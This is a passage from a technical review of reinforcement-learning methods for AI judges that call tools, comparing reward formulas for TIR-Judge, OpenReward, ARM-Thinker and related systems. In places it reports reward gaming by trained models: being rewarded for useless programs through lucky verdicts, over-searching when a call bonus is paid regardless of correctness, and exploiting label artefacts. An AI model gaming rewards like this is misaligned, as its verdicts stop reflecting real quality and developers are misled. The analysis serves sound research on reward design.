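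The gains are broader on the other two tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 programming tasks, answers picked by the pairwise 8B judge passed 42.8% of the time on average across three policy models, compared with 38.9% for RRM and 32.3% without selection. On IFEval, the judge raised the average for two policy models from 80.5% to 87.0%, while RRM raised it to 82.3%. Xu and colleagues leave training a policy model on TIR-Judge's verdicts for future work.

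### Programs that run and programs that help

Xu and colleagues counted code errors to show that TIR-Judge had learned more than the required output format. The table gives the error rates for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Judge | Syntax errors | Runtime errors | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with Python, untrained | 4.95% | 0.00% | 0.97% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 3.65% | 0.00% | 0.14% |
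| TIR-Judge-Zero | 1.20% | 0.00% | 0.17% |

Format errors were already rare before training, so fixing them can't explain much of the improvement. Fixing syntax errors can't either, because TIR-Judge-Zero scores 10 points higher on PPE than the untrained model with the same tool, but its syntax error rate is only about 4 points lower. Most of the gain must come from better programs, better use of their outputs or better reasoning in text.

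The zeros for runtime errors are surprising because Xu and colleagues also mention programs that refer to undefined variables, which fail at runtime. The cases they counted may not have included any such programs.

A program can also run without errors and give a false result. In one published failure, a user asks how to learn AI and wants exactly 150 words in a numbered list, with each item starting with a capital letter. TIR-Judge writes a program that searches the answer for numbers followed directly by a capital letter. The answer has seven numbered items, but each begins with the asterisks that mark bold text, so the program finds none, and the judge gives the answer 1 out of 10. Xu and colleagues note that reading the list would have been easier and more reliable.

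### Whether a right verdict shows that the call helped

Training might have rewarded the judge for that faulty program. If the answer about learning AI had been the worse one in a training pair, a score of 1 would probably have ranked it below the better answer, and the judge would have earned the verdict reward. Training would then have made the judge more likely to use the same search pattern again.

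Lucky verdicts are common when a judge has only two answers to choose from. Suppose a pairwise judge writes a program that settles the question in 40% of its trajectories. In the other 60%, the program checks the wrong thing and the judge guesses. The judge will be right in 70% of trajectories, 40% through a useful program and 30% through luck, so three out of seven rewarded trajectories will contain a useless program. With five answers, a guess is right only one time in five, and 23% of the rewarded trajectories contain a useless program. Listwise labels are thus more informative, but they account for less than 6% of TIR-Judge's training data.

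Reinforcement learning can work despite this much luck because it compares many trajectories. In the pairwise example, trajectories with the useless program are right 50% of the time, below the average of 70%, so their average advantage is −0.44, compared with +0.65 for trajectories with the useful program. Training therefore moves the judge towards the useful program, even though it rewards the useless one many times.

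The comparison fails if no trajectory contains a useful program. Every verdict is then a guess, and the rewards reinforce whichever programs happened to precede correct guesses. DAPO's filter rarely removes such prompts, because eight 50/50 guesses are all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time. A prompt on which the judge only guesses therefore looks like one of useful difficulty.

A trajectory can reach the right verdict even if it includes needless calls, so a right verdict is weak evidence that any particular call helped. It is better evidence if trajectories with the call succeed more often than those without it, as long as the two groups don't also differ in other ways, such as how careful the reasoning is.

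*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the related problem of judges that reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The judge lists its reasons, and training compares them with reasons written by people. The reward is

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is the verdict reward. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is average precision, which is higher when the judge gives more of the human reasons and puts them nearer the top of its list. Suppose people gave two reasons and the judge lists three. If its first and third reasons match, it earns (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If its second and third match, it earns 0.58. A right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing.

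For the two letters, the human reason might be that Response B is not all in capitals. A judge that preferred Response A for its friendlier tone would get no reward, even though its verdict was correct. However, a judge could run a useless program, find the lower-case words by reading, and get the full reward. The method also needs written reasons for every training example, whereas TIR-Judge needs only labels.

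Written reasons seem most valuable where it isn't obvious what makes an answer better. Hong and colleagues used annotators' reasons differently. They showed the reasons to a copy of the judge, which then guided the original judge's choice of each token. At 4 billion parameters, their best version raised accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench from 68.9% with training on verdicts alone to 78.0%. In mathematics, it made almost no difference (94.0% and 94.1%).

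## Judges trained to search the web and inspect images and documents

When TIR-Judge runs a program that counts Os, it only has to compare the resulting number with the requirement. But a search engine may return passages unrelated to the claim, and an image tool returns another image, so the judge still has to work out what the evidence shows and which answer it supports.

This makes tool use harder to learn from verdicts alone, because training then encourages calls only if they already make the judge more accurate. A judge that can't yet interpret search results gains little from searching, and may stop searching before it learns how. The four judges described below are trained with demonstrations, an extra reward for calls, or both, in addition to a reward for correct verdicts.

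### Answers written with and without a source

OpenReward compares long answers that depend on factual knowledge, such as explanations of a medical treatment or a research method. Labels for such pairs are expensive, because somebody has to check many claims in each answer. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, generated them automatically:

1. They sampled a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a research paper.
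2. A strong language model, such as DeepSeek-V3, wrote a question based on the document.
3. A language model answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document counts as the better one.

This produced over 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Of the test pairs, 500 are on Wikipedia topics, 500 on scientific research and 1,000 on medicine. The answers average almost 600 tokens, compared with about 50 in TARA, the dataset used to train Themis.

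The label records whether the model had the document when it wrote an answer, not whether the answer is right. If the model already knows the subject well, its answer without the document may be just as good. The wording can also reveal the label. In one pair from Hu and colleagues, the question is about a system for sorting French literary texts by genre. In one answer, the model begins by saying that the provided information doesn't discuss this, so it will rely on its own knowledge. A judge could learn to reject such answers without searching for anything.

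### A bonus for searching in the right place

OpenReward is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, without any demonstrations. It can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of research papers and the medical database PubMed, but not the live web. Its prompt encourages searching and tells it to stop after two failed attempts.

Each trajectory earns the reward

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

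where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for a correct choice of tool and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct verdict earns 1.5 with the right tool and 1 without it. A wrong verdict earns nothing, whatever the judge searched for. Hu and colleagues don't spell out what makes a choice correct, but it presumably means searching the collection that matches the question's domain. The bonus therefore doesn't depend on whether the results were useful.

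The researchers also trained three variants with different rewards. With the verdict reward alone, the judge avoided searching and its accuracy dropped noticeably. Its early searches probably improved its accuracy too little for training to reinforce searching. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference. When the judge could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

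One published example shows that a search may contribute little to a verdict. A user asks how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. OpenReward writes that Answer A is more detailed, then searches Wikipedia to check whether either answer missed anything important. The results are about Slavic influences, which the judge considers consistent with Answer A. It then chooses Answer A for the same reason it gave before the search, that the answer is more detailed. The verdict matches the label, so this trajectory would probably have earned the full reward of 1.5 in training.

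### What the 91% measures

The table gives accuracy on the new test pairs, averaged over the three domains. The general models with search used FacTool, an existing fact-checking toolkit.

| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1 7B, trained further on the same pairs | 68.0% | – |
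| OpenReward 4B | – | 82.0% |
| OpenReward 7B | – | 91.3% |

The best evidence for the value of search is OpenReward's 23-point lead over RM-R1, the text-only judge trained on the same pairs. But RM-R1 had already gone through other training, so search may not be the only cause. The test also favors search, because if the collection contains the document behind a question, a good query can find the text that the better answer draws on. Themis had a similar advantage on its weather questions.

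The medical results raise doubts about the labels. Without search, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels on only 33% of the medical pairs, Gemini-2.5-Pro on 36% and GPT-4o on 44%. With 1,000 pairs, these scores are too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. The three models must have tended to prefer the answer written without the document. Perhaps its fluency misled them, or it was often the better answer. Hu and colleagues report no expert check of the labels, so part of OpenReward's lead may come from learning how the pairs were made.

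OpenReward averages 78.5% on PandaLM and RewardBench, two established benchmarks with other kinds of pairs. The text-only RRM 7B averages 78.1%, although it trained on about 15 times as many examples. You et al. also found uneven gains on general-preference benchmarks when they compared five judges that carry out explicit checks.

A small human evaluation is more favorable to OpenReward. Three volunteers rated judgments on a scale from 1 to 3, using 30 cases from each of five datasets. For factuality, OpenReward averaged 2.83, compared with 2.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.73 for RM-R1.

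### Choosing training data for other models

Hu and colleagues then used OpenReward to choose preference pairs from UltraFeedback, on which its choices were 75.2% accurate, compared with 68.9% for RM-R1. They trained two policy models on the chosen pairs with DPO and tested them on TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA.

The 7-billion-parameter policy model averaged 45.9% before DPO, 47.1% after DPO with RM-R1's pairs, and 48.0% with OpenReward's. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 37.6%, 38.0% and 39.0%. Hu and colleagues report OpenReward's gains as 4.57% and 3.91%, which are relative increases equivalent to 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. OpenReward's pairs helped the larger model most on TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 39.0% to 43.3%. They didn't improve its TriviaQA score, which RM-R1's pairs raised by 1.3 points.

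### Cropping images and retrieving pages

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, trained a judge for answers about images and documents. It starts as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images, and has three kinds of tools:

- **Cropping:** The judge gives the coordinates of a box, and the tool returns that part of the image, enlarged if it is very small.
- **Page retrieval:** The judge asks for a page by number or searches a document with a query.
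- **Text checks:** Nineteen small programs test requirements such as word counts and keywords, and return true or false.

The first two tools return images that the judge still has to read. In *ARM-Thinker* (2026), a document search returns up to five pages side by side in a single image, according to the published supplement. The tool shrinks each page to at most 1,120 pixels on its longer side, and shrinks the combined image further if it is too large. Small print may be hard to read at that size.

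To build the training pairs that involve tools, Ding and colleagues took questions with known answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o mini write plausible but flawed alternative answers. They removed pairs that the starting model judged correctly in all five attempts. Stronger models then wrote demonstrations, and the researchers kept those with the right format, a correct verdict and, where the task needed tools, successful calls.

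The fine-tuning data contains about 40,000 general comparisons and 6,000 examples for the three kinds of tools. Ding and colleagues describe fine-tuning examples with explicit tool calls that teach the model correct tool use. This contradicts their claim that the judge learned to use tools purely through rewards, without curated demonstrations.

### Two stages of reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, ARM-Thinker goes through two stages of GRPO on about 20,000 image questions and 4,000 document questions. The first stage rewards the correct format and any attempt to call a tool, whether or not the verdict is right. The second stage uses this reward:

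$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{f}}+R_{\text{try}} & \text{wrong verdict, at least one call}\\ R_{\text{f}}+R_{\text{a}} & \text{right verdict, no successful call}\\ R_{\text{f}}+R_{\text{a}}+R_{\text{succ}} & \text{right verdict, at least one successful call}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{f}}$ rewards the format, $R_{\text{a}}$ the right verdict, $R_{\text{try}}$ an attempted call and $R_{\text{succ}}$ a successful one. Ding and colleagues describe $R_{\text{succ}}$ as credit for calls that directly contribute to a correct verdict, but the formula only requires that a call succeeded, so a needless crop gets the same bonus as a decisive one.

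The untrained model was less accurate with tools, which shows why it needed help to start using them. On V\*, a test of questions about small details in large images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.4% without tools and 50.3% with them. V\* tests answering questions rather than judging answers, but if cropping images also made a judge less accurate, a reward for correct verdicts would discourage it from cropping.

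Ding and colleagues compared three rewards while training ARM-Thinker with reinforcement learning. With rewards only for accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 tool calls per question and reached 77.5% accuracy. With a fixed bonus for calling tools, it made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5%. Their own reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. ARM-Thinker kept calling tools even without a bonus, whereas OpenReward largely stopped, possibly because ARM-Thinker had already learned to call tools from demonstrations before reinforcement learning began.

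### Results on ARMBench-VL

Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL to test judges on tasks that call for tools. Its 1,499 items are adapted from existing tests of how well models answer questions. For the image and document tasks, a large model expanded the correct answers and wrote wrong ones of similar style and length. In the instruction task, the judge reads one response and decides whether it meets a stated requirement. The table gives accuracy in percent.

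| Task | Items | Tool | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details in images | 550 | Cropping | 51.8 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Long documents | 460 | Page retrieval | 41.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Instruction following | 489 | Text checks | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Average | 1,499 | | 46.1 | 64.6 | 63.3 |

The table shows the largest gain, 28.4 points, on instruction following, where the tools return a computed true or false, even though reinforcement learning included no examples of that task. Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, since the untrained model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Gains were smaller on image details (15.8 points) and documents (11.3 points), although Ding and colleagues write that the largest gains came on long documents and image details.

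ARM-Thinker's document score of 52.4% is hardly better than chance. Most of these items have two answers to compare, and the rest have only one to judge, so guessing should score about 50%. With 460 items, a 2.4-point gap could easily be luck.

Much of the gain doesn't depend on calling tools. With its tools switched off, ARM-Thinker scored 59.2% on ARMBench-VL, 13.1 points above the untrained model. Switching the tools on added 5.4 points. On V\* and two similar tests of answering questions about images, tools added 3.2 to 4.2 points. These figures may overstate what the tools contribute, because ARM-Thinker was trained to use them. A judge trained on the same data without tools, like the one Xu and colleagues used for comparison, might score above 59.2%.

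Ding and colleagues also tested the judge on VL-RewardBench, which covers answers about images, and on RewardBench 2, which has only text. ARM-Thinker averaged 64.0% across these two benchmarks and ARMBench-VL, up from 47.8% for the untrained model. GPT-4o's average is slightly higher, at 64.9%, although Ding and colleagues write that ARM-Thinker surpasses it.

*VR-Thinker* uses reinforcement learning to train a reward model for visual generation to fetch visual evidence as it reasons. When all the visual input must fit in the first prompt, there is room for only a few frames, and the model tends to lose visual details during its reasoning.

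### Checking a solution forwards and backwards

A judge can also misread evidence because the answer under review has already biased its judgment. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in mathematics, where a flawed solution can look convincing line by line. Its judge checks each solution twice. A forward pass starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the previous one, and a backward pass starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets all the problem's conditions.

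Suppose a problem asks for a positive number whose square is 4, and the solution gives 2 and −2. The algebra is correct, so a forward check might accept the solution. A backward check would compare −2 with the requirement that the number be positive.

In each pass, the judge first divides the solution into small checks, without yet deciding whether anything is right. It then works through the checks and can call Python up to three times. Finally, it reviews its findings and answers "true" or "false". To rank several solutions, Zhang and colleagues average the probability that the judge gives to "true" over the two passes.

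A single model, Qwen3-4B, makes both passes. It was trained first on 15,000 demonstrations, filtered to keep only correct verdicts, and then with GRPO on 50,000 further examples. The reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing extra for tool calls. Because GRPO scales rewards within each group, this produces the same advantages as a reward of 1 or 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on 128 solutions per problem, all written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and Gaokao2023 is another mathematics benchmark.

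| Judge | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

AgentV-RL's headline improvement of 25.2 points on MATH500 is over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model that scored 53.8%. AgentV-RL gained 6.6 points over its own starting model. Python accounts for 1.6 of those points, or eight problems out of 500. With 64 solutions per problem instead of 128, Python made a difference of only one problem.

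Trajectories with correct verdicts contained slightly more Python calls on average (1.60) than those with wrong verdicts (1.34). Zhang and colleagues suggest that more calls help the judge verify correctly. But the judge may call Python more often on problems suited to it, such as those with explicit calculations, and these may also be easier to judge.

The judge's written criticism was also useful. After one round of revision, the policy model solved 84.2% of MATH500 with AgentV-RL's feedback and 80.0% with feedback from the prompted Qwen3-4B. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it solved 12 with AgentV-RL's feedback and 5 with the prompted model's. After a second round with AgentV-RL's feedback, it solved only 10 of the AIME problems. The judge's two passes together use more than three times as many tokens as the prompted judge.

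### Asking about an image without repeating the claim

The wording of a call matters more when the tool has to interpret an image. If a solution describes a graph as a parabola, asking the tool whether that is true suggests the answer. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains its judge to ask what shape the graph has instead. The tool receives the image and this question but not the solution, and the judge compares the reply with the solution's claim. This keeps the solution from influencing the tool, though the tool can still misread the image.

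TIM-PRM is a process reward model for mathematics problems with images. It marks each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Kuang and colleagues first examined 57 errors made by an earlier model, VisualPRM, which had missed false descriptions of the image in 20 cases and false background knowledge in eight. Another 19 errors were low scores given to first steps, which often just restate the problem.

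Before judging a step, TIM-PRM writes a plan that identifies whether the step requires looking at the image, using outside knowledge or checking the logic. It can then call a tool, analyze its output and give a verdict. A calculation that follows directly from earlier steps may not need a tool call.

The judge learns only from demonstrations written by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B. Kuang and colleagues kept the demonstrations whose verdicts agreed with labels from Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how often a solution continued from a given step reaches the right final answer. They blame this kind of label for VisualPRM's errors on first steps, because even a sound first step gets a low value if the problem is hard. Their own labels may have some of the same bias, although they use only high-confidence ones. Most steps in the data are correct, so the training loss gives extra weight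 to solutions that contain an error.

The main results are macro F1 scores on VisualProcessBench, where people have labeled every step. Macro F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect steps, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The 2-billion-parameter TIM-PRM scored 60.3, compared with 51.1 for Qwen3-VL-2B, a general model of the same size. At 8 billion parameters, TIM-PRM scored 61.7 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.1. On MathVision, one of the benchmark's five parts, the larger TIM-PRM scored 3.4 points lower than Qwen3-VL-8B. The method seems to help a small judge considerably but a larger one very little.

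### The four judges compared

| Judge | Tools | Source of labels | Training | Direct reward for calls? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | Search of Wikipedia, research papers and PubMed | Whether the model had the source document | GRPO | Yes, if the verdict is right | 91.3% on its own test pairs, against 68.0% for a text-only judge trained on them |
| ARM-Thinker | Cropping, page retrieval, text checks | Known answers paired with generated flawed ones, and existing preferences | Demonstrations, then two stages of GRPO | Yes, including some reward with wrong verdicts | 64.6% on ARMBench-VL, against 59.2% with tools off |
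| AgentV-RL | Python | Whether the solution is correct | Demonstrations, then GRPO | No | 79.0% on MATH500, against 77.4% without Python |
| TIM-PRM | Questions about the image | Monte Carlo tree search | Demonstrations | No reinforcement learning | Macro F1 of 61.7, against 61.1 for a general model of the same size |

The two judges rewarded directly for calling tools are the ones that have to interpret passages or images. AgentV-RL learned to use Python without such a reward, but it had demonstrations of Python calls. OpenReward had no demonstrations, so its failure to search without a bonus doesn't show that learning to search always requires a bonus. Training OpenReward on demonstrations first, then rewarding only its verdicts, would test whether the bonus is necessary.

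## Rewarding useful calls and penalizing wasteful ones

OpenReward searched properly only when its reward included a bonus for searching. A reward can also discourage calls that fail or add nothing. TIR-Judge does this by giving full reward for a correct verdict only if the judge's calls meet certain conditions.

### TIR-Judge's reward for clean calls

Xu and colleagues give each trajectory the reward

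$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

- $R_c$ is the verdict reward.
- $R_t$ is 1 if the trajectory has at most three calls and every program runs without an error. Otherwise it is 0.
- $R_f$ is 1 if the judge puts its verdict and its code in the required format. On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the judge must also make no calls at all.

A correct verdict earns 1.0 if it meets every condition and 0.1 if it breaks any of them. A wrong verdict earns nothing, even if the code was good.

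Suppose a judge writes eight trajectories for one prompt. Three are correct and contain no faulty or forbidden calls, three are correct but contain one, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.46.

| Trajectories | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the verdict reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct and clean | 1.0 | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| 3 correct, with a faulty or forbidden call | 0.1 | −0.68 | +0.58 |
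| 2 wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −1.73 |

Training discourages a correct verdict with a bad call about three quarters as strongly as a wrong verdict. It also discourages wrong verdicts only about half as strongly as it would with the verdict reward alone. In this group, the judge learns more about writing clean code than about avoiding wrong verdicts.

The small reward of 0.1 matters mainly when the judge can't yet write clean code. If three trajectories are correct but faulty and the other five are wrong, the faulty ones get an advantage of +1.29, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If even one of the eight trajectories is both correct and clean, the mean reward is at least 0.125, so every faulty trajectory gets a negative advantage.

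The conditions apply to the whole trajectory. If the judge makes a typing mistake in its first program, reads the error message, fixes the program and reaches the right verdict, it still earns only 0.1.

### Skipped calls and lucky guesses

Xu and colleagues don't state the value of $R_t$ for a trajectory without calls. It must be 1 on safety and helpfulness prompts, because otherwise no trajectory on them could earn more than 0.1. It is presumably 1 everywhere, since a trajectory without calls has no program errors. If so, a judge that skips a call it needs and guesses correctly would earn the full reward.

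Calling a tool can still earn a higher reward on average. The invented judge from earlier sections finds the letter with enough Os 60% of the time by reading and 90% of the time with a program, so it earns an average of 0.60 by reading and 0.90 with a program that runs without errors. Errors reduce the second figure. If the judge always repairs its errors and remains 90% accurate, reading earns more only when more than 37% of its trajectories contain an error. But if the judge is already right 85% of the time by reading, reading earns more once just over 6% of trajectories contain an error. A judge that still makes occasional mistakes in its code could therefore learn to avoid calls that would make it slightly more accurate.

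The formula also doesn't penalize needless calls, as long as there are no more than three and they run without errors. A correct verdict with one useful program earns 1.0, and adding two useless programs doesn't change the score.

The ban on calls in chat and safety tasks works like a fixed rule based on task type. It prevents many needless calls, but it also penalizes useful ones. If a chat reply divides a restaurant bill among seven people, a judge that checks the division in Python would lose 90% of its reward.

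### Charging a fee for each call

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the usual rewards for tool use in one formula:

$$R(\tau) = r(\tau) + \lambda_f\, r_{\text{fmt}}(\tau) + \big[\lambda_t\, w(q)\, r_{\text{tool}}(\tau) - \lambda_n\, n(\tau)\big]$$

Here $r$ rewards a correct answer and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ the right format. The terms in brackets depend on the calls. The first is a bonus whose weight $w(q)$ can vary with the question $q$, and the second is a penalty for each of the $n$ calls.

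The simplest way to discourage needless calls is to subtract a fixed penalty $c$ from the reward for each call. A trajectory with one call then has an average reward of $p_1 - c$, and a trajectory without one has an average reward of $p_0$. Calling therefore gives a higher average reward when $p_1 - p_0 > c$, which is the condition for a worthwhile call when a correct verdict is worth 1.

GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, so even a tiny penalty for tool calls can have a large effect. Suppose the judge samples eight trajectories for a prompt and all eight verdicts are correct, but four trajectories make one call and the others make none. The rewards differ only by the penalty, so the four trajectories with a call get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.001. This helps on an easy prompt, where the calls are unnecessary.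 But the advantages are the same when all eight verdicts are wrong, so the penalty also discourages calls on hard prompts, where the judge may still need to learn how to use the tool.

Xu and colleagues train TIR-Judge with DAPO, which drops any group of responses that are all correct or all wrong. A penalty on tool calls would therefore have no effect on prompts that TIR-Judge always gets right, where needless calls are easiest to identify. A developer who adds such a penalty should keep the all-correct groups in the training data.

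### Scaling the penalty to the difficulty of the question

EAPO penalizes extra calls mainly on easy questions. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, developed it for models that answer questions, using a search engine and a Python interpreter. The model writes 16 trajectories for each question, and the system forbids tools in at least two of them, because otherwise very few trajectories would be tool-free. The reward depends on two quantities:

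$$\varepsilon_i = e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}, \qquad \tilde R_i = \big[d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon_i\big]R_i$$

Here, $c_i$ is the number of calls in trajectory $i$, and $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct trajectory. The difficulty $d$ is the share of the 16 trajectories that have a wrong answer, and $R_i$ is the reward before the penalty. A trajectory without calls always has $\varepsilon_i = 1$.

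For example, suppose each extra call halves $\varepsilon_i$. A correct trajectory with two extra calls earns 0.34 if 14 of the 16 trajectories are correct, but 0.91 if only two are.

On search questions, EAPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls per question from 2.87 with ordinary GRPO to 2.08, and raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 46.8 to 51.6. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the number of calls did not fall (0.96 with GRPO and 0.99 with EAPO). EAPO also weights tokens according to the model's confidence, so the penalty may not explain all of the gain in accuracy.

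The model still seems to make many needless calls on easy problems. Before EAPO training, it solves 90.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without tools. After training, it solves 92.0% and makes about one call per problem. This is possibly because the forced tool-free trajectories come from a prompt that forbids tools, so the model may not learn to skip tools when the prompt allows them.

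### Answering first and searching afterwards

Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, test whether a question-answering model needs to search by making it answer first. If the first answer $a_1$ is good enough, the model earns a reward only if it stops there. If it is not, the model earns a reward only for searching and giving a better second answer $a_2$. Leaving out the format conditions, the reward is

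$$R = \begin{cases}F_1(a_1) & \text{first answer good, no search}\\ F_1(a_2) & \text{first answer poor, then a search}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $F_1$ measures the overlap with the known answer.

Half of the training questions came from MuSiQue, a set of questions about facts that take several steps to find, and half came from MMLU. The trained 7-billion-parameter model searched on 97.5% of questions in HotpotQA, a test similar to MuSiQue, and on 1.8% of MMLU questions. It scored 70.9% on MMLU, slightly above the 69.8% of a comparison model that never searched on those questions.

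The model may mainly have learned to recognize the type of question, even though its behavior looks like good judgment about when to search. MMLU is multiple-choice, whereas MuSiQue and HotpotQA are not. On GSM8K, which resembles neither training set, the model searched on 14.6% of problems and solved 71.8%, while the comparison model made no searches and solved 82.6%.

### When there are only two possible verdicts

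EAPO and SEM both treat a correct answer without a tool as evidence that the tool was unnecessary. A pairwise judge can pick the right answer half the time by guessing, so both methods would often penalize a call the judge needed.

The table gives the average reward for the invented judge that counts Os. For EAPO, 14 of the 16 trajectories contain one program, and each extra call halves $\varepsilon_i$.

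| Reward | Running a program | Reading only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correct verdict minus a fee of 0.05 per call | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| TIR-Judge's formula, with a code error in 5% of trajectories | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| EAPO | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SEM | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Under EAPO, using the program no longer gives the judge a reward advantage, even though it makes the judge much more accurate. At least one of the two forced tool-free trajectories is correct 84% of the time, so every call in the group then counts as extra. A weaker penalty would restore the advantage.

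A more serious problem with SEM is that it would teach a pairwise judge never to use the tool. If the judge's first verdict is correct with probability $p_0$ and its verdict after a call with probability $p_1$, its expected reward is $(1-p_0)\,p_1$ for calling and $p_0$ for stopping. A pairwise judge can always achieve a $p_0$ of at least 0.5 by guessing, so the reward for stopping is always at least as high. With five answers to choose from, a judge that can only guess without the tool but is 90% accurate with it would have an expected reward of 0.20 for stopping and 0.72 for calling.

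These methods therefore need changes to suit a pairwise judge. A developer could require a correct verdict in both answer orders, which random guessing achieves only a quarter of the time. The developer could also run many tool-free trajectories and reduce the reward for calls only if those trajectories are correct about as often as the ones that use tools. A small fixed penalty for calls is safer than either method in its original form, because it doesn't depend on whether another trajectory happened to guess correctly.

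### Credit for finding the necessary evidence

A reward can also depend on what a call finds out. *Making Every Tool Call Count* does this for models that answer questions about images. Before the main training, a teacher model reads the trained model's own attempts at each question and writes a list of $N$ necessary steps. Each step has a goal, a tool and the information that the tool should provide. During training, a language model compares every call with this list, and the trajectory earns

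$$R_{\text{NTEP}} = \frac{\lambda_g\,(H_{\text{goal}} - M_{\text{goal}}) + (1-\lambda_g)\,H_{\text{info}} - \lambda_d\, D_{\text{dup}}}{N}$$

$H_{\text{goal}}$ counts the necessary goals the model pursued, and $H_{\text{info}}$ counts the pieces of necessary information it stated after reading the tool outputs. $M_{\text{goal}}$ counts calls that match no goal, and $D_{\text{dup}}$ counts repeated calls for the same goal. The amount computed from these counts is multiplied by a weight and added to the rewards for the answer and the format.

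For the two letters, the list might contain two steps, counting the Os and checking the capitals. With both weights at 0.5, a judge that does both and states the results earns 1. A judge that only counts the Os earns 0.5, or 0.25 if it counts them twice. A judge that guesses without making a call earns 0, even if its verdict is correct. This reward detects skipped calls, which fees and TIR-Judge's formula do not.

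The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier agent of similar size. The two models were trained differently, so the new reward may not explain the whole gap. On questions that require search, the trained model scored 60.6%, while Qwen3-VL-8B without tools scored 24.4%. On questions about visual details, they scored 83.4% and 81.4%, respectively.

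This approach should suit judges because it distinguishes a verdict the judge checked from a lucky guess. But the list of steps doesn't change during training. If the judge learns to spot lower-case words reliably by reading, it still loses reward for not running a program, so the reward starts to encourage needless calls. Each training pair also needs its own list, since the necessary checks depend on the answers as well as the question.

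*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of this idea for small models that solve mathematics problems. Its reward encourages calculator calls if the reference solution contains them and discourages them otherwise. Across five models, the full method was on average 5.5 points more accurate than the best earlier method with tools, but this gain includes the effect of training on demonstrations. The reference shows which calculations a worked solution contains, but the model may be able to do some of them without help. Such a reference would have the same weakness for a judge.

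### Replaying a single decision

Another way to find out whether a call helped is to return to the point just before it and try something else. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CIPO*, do this with agents that carry out tasks. Their agents can use single tools or "skills", which are fixed sequences of several tool calls. For each task, an agent makes two attempts. The system then goes back to the first point in each attempt where the agent could have used a skill instead of a single tool, or the reverse. It makes the other choice there and lets the agent continue. The difference between the two outcomes,

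$$\Delta = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - R_{\text{task}}(\tau'),$$

limited to a certain range, becomes an extra reward. Here $\tau$ is the original attempt and $\tau'$ is the alternative.

In a preliminary analysis, skills worked better at 37% of the decision points examined and single tools at 21%, with no clear difference at the rest. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO did not learn to tell these cases apart. CIPO improved task success on models from two families, and the gain did not come simply from using skills more often.

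CIPO compares two ways of using tools, but a judge could use the same method to compare calling with not calling. In the counting example, the average difference over many comparisons is 0.30, which equals the gain in accuracy, so lucky guesses add noise to the result but don't bias it. When a call makes no difference and the judge guesses both times, a quarter of comparisons make the call look useful and another quarter make it look harmful. Training would need many comparisons for these errors to cancel out.

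The method can also detect skipped calls if the system adds a call where the judge made none. But CIPO replays only one decision per attempt, so a judge that makes three calls would get direct feedback on only one.

### A separate model that scores calls

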